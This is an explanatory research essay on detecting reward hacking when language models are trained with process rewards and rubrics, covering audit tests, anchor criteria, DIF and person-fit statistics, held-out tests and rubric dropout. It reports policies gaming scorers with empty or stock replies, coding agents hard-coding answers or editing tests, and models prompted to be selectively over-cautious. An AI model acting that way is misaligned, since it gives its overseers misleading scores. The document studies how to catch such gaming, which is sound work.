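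Process reward models first proved useful for choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its choices were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. But these models had a poor record as a source of rewards in training, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists them among its unsuccessful attempts.

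### Why adding up step scores fails

Cheng and colleagues trace much of the trouble to a mismatch in how step scores are combined. People who use a process reward model to choose a solution typically judge each solution by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones.

One of their examples has nine steps. The first three plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with the first mistake at step 5. The table shows each step's score and the credit it receives under two rules, without discounting. Positive credit makes a step more likely in future.

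| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

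The answer is wrong, but the sum strongly reinforces the planning steps and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. After enough updates, the policy writes plans and never carries them out. Longer responses can also earn more points because they have more steps. Rewarding an agent for its level of progress at every turn creates the same incentive.

The minimum rule gives every step up to the worst one the lowest score in the response, and every later step 0. Here steps 1 to 7 would get −0.70 and steps 8 and 9 would get nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softened version, which first multiplies each score r by a weight

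exp(−r/T) / (the sum of the same expression over all steps)

and then adds up the weighted scores from each step onwards. Low scores get most of the weight, and as T approaches 0 the result approaches the exact minimum. The table uses T = 1, while the training runs used T = 0.1.

### What the minimum changed in training

Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The best saved version trained with the minimum reached 49.3. A model trained only on whether the final answer was right reached 48.3 and took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

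Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the process scores shot up while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads left to right and judges each step without information about whether more will follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. The same thing happened in every run that relied on process scores alone.

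The rule strengthens this incentive, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the scorer gives an empty response a high score, attempting the problem can only lower that score. The published scores also come from the best version saved during each run, which makes a method look better than it is if its performance later collapses.

Cheng and colleagues then supplied the correct answers to 800 of the roughly 8,000 training problems and added a reward for getting them right. Training stayed stable, and the average rose to 53.3. That is about 5 points above the model trained on final answers, but almost all of the lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5 and the final-answer model scored 60.0. Over the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged 46.0, compared with 45.3. It also came first with two other base models, by smaller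 margins, so it probably helps, but perhaps not by 5 points.

Even this combination can fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores on another model, training went well until step 361, when a few long, highly repetitive responses happened to end with the right answer. These responses passed the final-answer check, and the process scorer's training data contained no such repetition. Performance collapsed within five updates.

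### Learning which step failed

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a process reward model without step labels, using only whether each solution's final answer is right. They assume that a wrong answer means at least one wrong step and a right answer means none, and train the model to locate the wrong steps on that basis.

At each step, the model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains a mistake. Ideally this probability stays near 0 until the first mistake, then jumps to nearly 1. It should stay there, because later steps can't remove a mistake already made.

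To train the model, Jia and colleagues have to combine these probabilities into one prediction about the final answer. Taking the highest one failed because the last probability covers the whole solution, so the model could predict the answer from that one alone and gave trivial values everywhere else. They therefore use an average that weights each probability p in proportion to exp(p/α), so that every step, including the early ones, influences the prediction. With α = 1, probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.67, which is between the plain average of 0.50 and the maximum of 0.95.

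On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake, their model averaged 40.2 out of 100 with a 7-billion-parameter base, and the best competing method without human step labels averaged 38.1. With a 3-billion-parameter base, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Several competitors did better on the hardest of the four problem sets with the larger base. Human labels still help a great deal. A similarly sized model that Cheng and colleagues trained on the human-labeled PRM800K dataset scored 57.5.

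A solution can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The 2022 study found this in up to an eighth of solutions with correct answers, and each such case gives this method a false label. Jia and colleagues tested their model on finding mistakes and choosing among solutions but didn't use it as a training reward, so nobody has shown that it would hold up better in training than the scorer that rewarded "Thank you". Because the model needs no step labels, though, a team could retrain it cheaply on the policy's newest solutions.

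### The weakest link and the first failure

The minimum rule and the sequential model both treat reasoning as a chain that one failure can break, but they assign credit differently. In the nine-step example, a sequential model would record four passed steps and a failure at step 5, and treat steps 6 to 9 as missing. The exact minimum is set by the worst step, step 7, and gives steps 1 to 7 the same negative credit, which makes the four sound steps less likely along with the mistake. The method of Jia and colleagues is closer to the sequential model, because the first mistake determines the label of every step after it.

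The minimum also does not account for the length of the chain, whereas in the sequential model every extra step that can fail lowers the chance of finishing.

BEACON also resembles the sequential model in how it chooses runs for comparison. It compares the actions in a segment with runs that got equally far, just as the sequential model estimates a step's difficulty only from runs that reached it. But BEACON averages over the runs that completed the milestone, while the sequential model also includes those that reached the step and failed.

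Agents often make mistakes and then correct them. If the pipeline agent mistypes a query, reads the error message and corrects the query, it has lost perhaps ten seconds, but scoring the run by its worst step would give the whole run a low score. That low score is appropriate for a proof with a false line in the middle. For the pipeline, it makes more sense to score the state of the records and tables, because a corrected mistake no longer affects it.

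## Finding out whether a rising score still means better work

Almost any reward a policy can learn from will rise during training, either because the work is getting better or because the policy has found another way to earn points. The reward curve can look the same in both cases.

A measurement model alone can't show whether a rising score still means better work, because it treats passed steps as evidence of ability. That inference works as long as ability is the main reason agents pass. Training directly increases the number of passed steps by whatever means the policy finds, and becoming more able is only one of them.

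### One faked criterion

Suppose a grader checks the pipeline agent's written reports against four criteria, and Rasch's model fits the results of many ordinary agents. The policy starts with an ability of 0, and its reports meet 1.62 of the four criteria on average.

During training, the policy starts including the sentence "add validation and monitoring" in every report, because the grader accepts it as a way to prevent any fault from recurring. The policy changes nothing else. Its average score rises to 2.50, and the ability that best fits this average is 1.16.

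| Criterion | Difficulty | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Rate predicted at ability 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the faulty component | −1 | 73% | 73% | 90% |
| Gives the night it first failed | 0 | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| Lists the damaged records | 1 | 27% | 27% | 54% |
| Proposes a way to prevent a repeat | 2 | 12% | 100% | 30% |

The calculation is correct, but the formula assumes that passes come from ability, and this policy's passes no longer do. A two-parameter model could make the problem worse. If only strong agents used to meet the last criterion, that criterion would have high discrimination, and faking it would raise the estimate even more.

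The table also shows that we can catch the problem by comparing expected and actual rates. An agent of ability 1.16 should list the damaged records in 54% of its reports, but this one does so in 27%.

### Kentucky's test scores

Schools can raise scores in similar ways. In the 1990s, Kentucky tested pupils with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which relied heavily on written answers that people scored with rubrics. Policymakers in several states hoped that such tests would avoid the coaching and inflated scores that multiple-choice tests had produced. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers statewide could together earn millions of dollars in bonuses if scores rose enough, while schools that fell short could face sanctions such as outside intervention.

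Koretz and Barron (1999), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, compared gains on KIRIS with gains on other tests, including the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that carried no rewards or sanctions for schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS, enough to move an average pupil past 77% of the original group, but fell slightly on NAEP. In mathematics, the KIRIS gains from 1992 to 1996 were roughly four times the NAEP gains, so there was some real improvement, but much less than the KIRIS scores indicated.

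In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), Kentucky's teachers attributed the early score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects to this kind of comparison in a similar dispute in Texas, arguing that scores should rise faster on a test that matches the state's curriculum than on a generic one. That can explain some of the difference, but it is a weaker explanation for Kentucky's reading scores, because parents want children who can read, and a large gain in reading ought to show up at least a little on another reading test. Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that Kentucky's gains were "bogus". In a separate piece there that year, he argued that scores on even a well-aligned test become inflated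 if teachers neglect material it leaves out, and that coaching is possible because the content, format and scoring are predictable from year to year.

Kentucky was an extreme case. Across 26 states from 2003 to 2005, gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations.

### Audit tests

A test used like NAEP is called an audit test. It covers roughly the same skills as the test with consequences, but nobody has much reason to prepare for it. If scores on the two tests rise together, the gain is probably real.

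Separate audit tests aren't always available, and pupils may not try as hard on them when nothing depends on the result. Koretz and others therefore proposed putting audit questions inside the main test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests where earlier work had found score inflation. The audit questions worked as expected in many cases, even though the design made inflation hard to detect.

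An audit should measure how much scores changed as well as whether the ranking held. *Myths of official measurement* compares official school tests in an Indian state with an independent audit. The official results greatly exaggerated how much pupils knew but ranked schools and pupils in much the same order as the audit. A team that checks only whether the training grader and a better grader rank agent policies in the same order could likewise miss inflated scores, because the ranking won't show the problem if every policy has learned to exploit the training grader in the same way.

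Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, warn against validating a test when little depends on it and examining its use for accountability only later. Similarly, a rubric that worked well on untrained agents may not work as well once agents are trained against it. An audit set for the pipeline might contain another company's data, kinds of faults that never occurred in training, and a different program to check the repairs.

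### Anchor criteria and drifting difficulties

An evaluator can build an audit into the rubric by keeping some criteria out of the reward and having a trusted grader score them throughout training. These anchor criteria have to cover the same kind of work as the rewarded criteria, but they can't be near-copies, because a trick that satisfies a rewarded criterion will also satisfy a near-copy of it.

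Anchors are necessary because a rewarded criterion that gets easier to fake can look exactly like an increase in ability. If every rewarded criterion becomes c units easier, the chance of meeting one changes from F(θ − b) to

F(θ − (b − c)) = F((θ + c) − b)

where F is Rasch's curve. The right-hand side is the chance for an agent that is c units more able, so no analysis of the rewarded criteria alone can distinguish the two explanations.

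Now suppose the policy from the earlier example both learns its stock sentence and really improves. The anchors have a difficulty of 0, and the policy's pass rate on them rises from 50% to 62%, which puts its new ability at 0.5.

| Criterion | Before | Predicted at ability 0.5 | Observed after | Old difficulty | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| Names the component | 73% | 82% | 82% | −1 | −1 |
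| Prevents a repeat | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2 | −2.4 |

The new difficulty in the last row is 0.5 − ln(0.95/0.05) = −2.4. Naming the component improved about as much as the anchors did, but preventing a repeat became more than four units easier. Psychometricians call a change like this parameter drift. It is a form of differential item functioning (DIF), in which two groups of equal ability, here runs from before and after training, have different chances of passing an item.

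A common test for DIF, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, doesn't require a fitted IRT model. The evaluator sorts runs by how many anchors they pass and compares the groups at each level:

| Anchors passed | Before: met criterion | Before: did not | After: met criterion | After: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Many | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The odds of meeting the criterion rose ninefold among runs that passed few anchors and fourfold among the others. To combine the levels, the procedure uses

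odds ratio = Σ(met after × not met before / n) / Σ(not met after × met before / n)

where n is the number of runs at that level. The result is about 6. If the criterion had changed only as much as the anchors, it would be close to 1.

Matching runs on their total score instead would be a mistake if the policy can fake several criteria, because the total would include the faked points. A criterion the policy hasn't faked could even appear to have become harder. In *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) contrast anchoring on scores with anchoring on items. To explore whether DIF could help separate real gains from inflation, they compared five states that had large gains in NAEP mathematics with five that had small gains.

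When a criterion has several score levels, a single figure for the whole criterion can hide where the change occurred. Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Differential Step Functioning*, recommend testing each step between levels separately. For example, if a grader rates diagnoses from 0 to 3, a policy might learn a phrase that turns a 1 into a 2 without making a 3 any more likely.

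Drift is a reason to read some runs, but it doesn't prove that the score has become misleading, because a policy rewarded for preventing repeats should improve at that faster than at anything unrewarded. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, likewise describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. The evaluator needs to look at what the reports now propose.

Small shifts may also be noise. With 200 independent runs and a pass rate near 50%, one anchor estimates ability with a standard error of about 0.14. Five independent anchors reduce that to about 0.06. Anchors also become less reliable if a team keeps using them to choose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), because this selects for high anchor scores even though they aren't in the reward. The team should therefore keep some anchors unused until the end.

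### Improbable patterns of passes

Person-fit statistics look for patterns that are unlikely at a given ability. Take four independent criteria with difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2 and an agent of ability 0. The chance that it meets only the two easiest is

0.731 × 0.5 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.235

and the chance that it meets only the two hardest is

0.269 × 0.5 × 0.269 × 0.119 = 0.0043

Both runs score 2 in total, so Rasch's model gives them the same ability estimate, but the first pattern is about 55 times as likely as the second.

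The most common statistic, l_z, puts such probabilities on a standard scale. To compute it, the evaluator takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. Here the expected value is −2.22 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so l_z is 0.9 for passing the two easiest criteria and −3.6 for passing the two hardest. When items allow partial credit, the evaluator uses the probability of the score each item received. Four criteria are too few for a reliable test, so in practice the evaluator would combine many tasks.

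Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models to be unusually cautious on a safety test of 196 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, then used this statistic to detect those models. It flagged 90% of runs when models were extra cautious only in their weakest category of harm, and 97% when they were extra cautious only after a trigger phrase. It flagged 35% when they were cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher score.

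To catch those cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a second test that compared each model's ability on 40 items with its past results. It flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and at least one of the two tests caught 94–97% of runs of every type. The second test is of little use during training because training is supposed to change ability. A policy that learns to fake all the criteria about equally could therefore escape both tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that models trained to evade detection may be harder to catch than models that only follow a prompt.

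Even where the statistic works, many of its alarms will be false. Suppose an auditor screens 100 trained policies, ten of which exploit part of the grader. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the statistic flags nine of those ten and nine of the other 90, so half of the flagged policies do not exploit the grader.

An odd pattern can have ordinary explanations. A policy trained mainly on databases may repair records better than it writes reports. The difficulty estimates may come from older agents that struggled with something newer agents do easily. The criteria may also depend on each other in ways the model doesn't account for.

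### Held-out tests and independent judges

Programmers often check for cheating by testing a program on cases its author hasn't seen. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that this helped little when an AI judge was already checking for cheating. The study gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, it hid 30% of the tests, up to ten, and gave the agents the rest, along with the script that ran the tests. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests.

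Across three commercial agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test:

| What the program did | Number |
|---|---|
| Cheated, for instance by hard-coding answers | 7 |
| Used a shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| Used a correct but slow method | 3 |
| Missed an unusual case | 1 |

So four of the 14 were honest attempts. The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three from Claude Code used a shortcut that passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible with hidden results didn't expose them.

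An AI judge that read the problem and the program did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But the whole comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly reviewed programs that some automatic check had flagged, so they could have missed others. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which judges did much worse on large software projects.

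Hidden tests are still worth having because they take few resources to run and an agent can't sway them with comments addressed to the judge. They should check for different kinds of problems than the visible tests do. In the pipeline, a night with missing sales or a changed date format tests more than another night with duplicate sales, which the visible nights already largely cover.

These agents also hadn't trained on the benchmark's visible tests. A policy trained on the same tests for hundreds of updates has far more opportunity to learn their answers, so hidden tests might catch more cheating there. Faulty tests seem to encourage cheating too. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, the three agents hard-coded answers in 22% to 44% of attempts, compared with 0% to 2.1% on the other problems.

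### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the reward for faking. At every training step, their method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward but keeps at least three, so a stock sentence that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time.

At a given training step, all the answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset of criteria. Otherwise GRPO would compare answers scored on different criteria, and an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

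If the method drops each criterion independently with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels. What changes is the noise. The variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × (the sum of the squared contributions from each criterion)

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. An advantage that rests on a single criterion therefore becomes less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

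They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently graded each model's answers to questions not in the training data, using different rubrics. When the reward used the full rubric, Claude's medical score for the largest model rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. By then the science answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every one reached the length limit.

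The table gives the average independent score over steps 400 to 600:

| Model | Medical: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains reach 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. The training reward on the full rubric was nearly the same in every condition (97.6% to 98.0% for the largest medical model), so it did not show these differences.

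Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The largest science model lost 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Stopping near the peak would have been much better than training to step 600 with either reward. A team that can run regular independent grading should use it to decide when to stop, and treat dropping criteria as extra protection.

The medical gains may be mostly chance. Yang and colleagues trained nearly every setting once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, while the single run with the full rubric scored 23.2. The science results are more convincing, because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes. In the medical runs with the largest model, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria matched or beat the full rubric, and dropping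 60% scored slightly lower.

The method works less well when criteria are similar. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is removed independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similarly worded criteria as a block, which raises the chance of losing all three to 50%. Block removal beat independent removal by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. But the 2.8 comes from the medical model with repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs for that model, independent removal leads by 1.1 points.

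POW3R, which shifts weight towards the criteria whose verdicts vary most, scored 27.0 on the medical questions, below the full rubric's 28.2. It scored slightly higher than a plain weighted sum in earlier results, but those measured the share of rubric points earned, which is closer to what training optimizes.

The independent grader could also be biased. If its bias changed as the policy changed, for example by scoring the policy's style lower and lower, that could account for some of the decline. The method also suits long rubrics, like the medical ones that averaged about 30 criteria, better than short lists of essential steps. With four pipeline steps, removing the repair step from the reward for even one update would reward agents for leaving the records wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but they haven't tested this.

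### A checklist for training on partial credit

Before training:

1. Grade gaming probes and edited copies of good runs, and fix the rubric if any of them earns credit it shouldn't.
2. Set aside anchor criteria and audit tasks that differ in kind from the training tasks. Lock away half of the audit tasks until the end.
3. Have a trusted grader score runs from the untrained policy and several other agents, and use the results to estimate the difficulty of every criterion.

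During training:

4. Every 25 to 50 updates, have an independent grader score a sample of runs, and calculate the exploitation rate for newly earned credit. If this costs too much, track the self-internalization gap between less frequent checks.
5. Compare the rewarded criteria with the anchors, and read runs that earned credit on whichever criterion has drifted most.
6. If the independent score falls at two or three checks in a row while the reward rises, stop. Return to the best earlier checkpoint and fix the criterion or grader before continuing.

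After training:

7. Run the locked audit tasks once on both the untrained policy and the chosen checkpoint, with the same grader for both.
8. Read the runs with the most improbable patterns, and also a random sample of the rest, because a policy that fakes everything may leave no unusual pattern.
9. Re-estimate the difficulties, with the unused anchors fixing the scale, before using the rubric to compare the trained policy with other agents.
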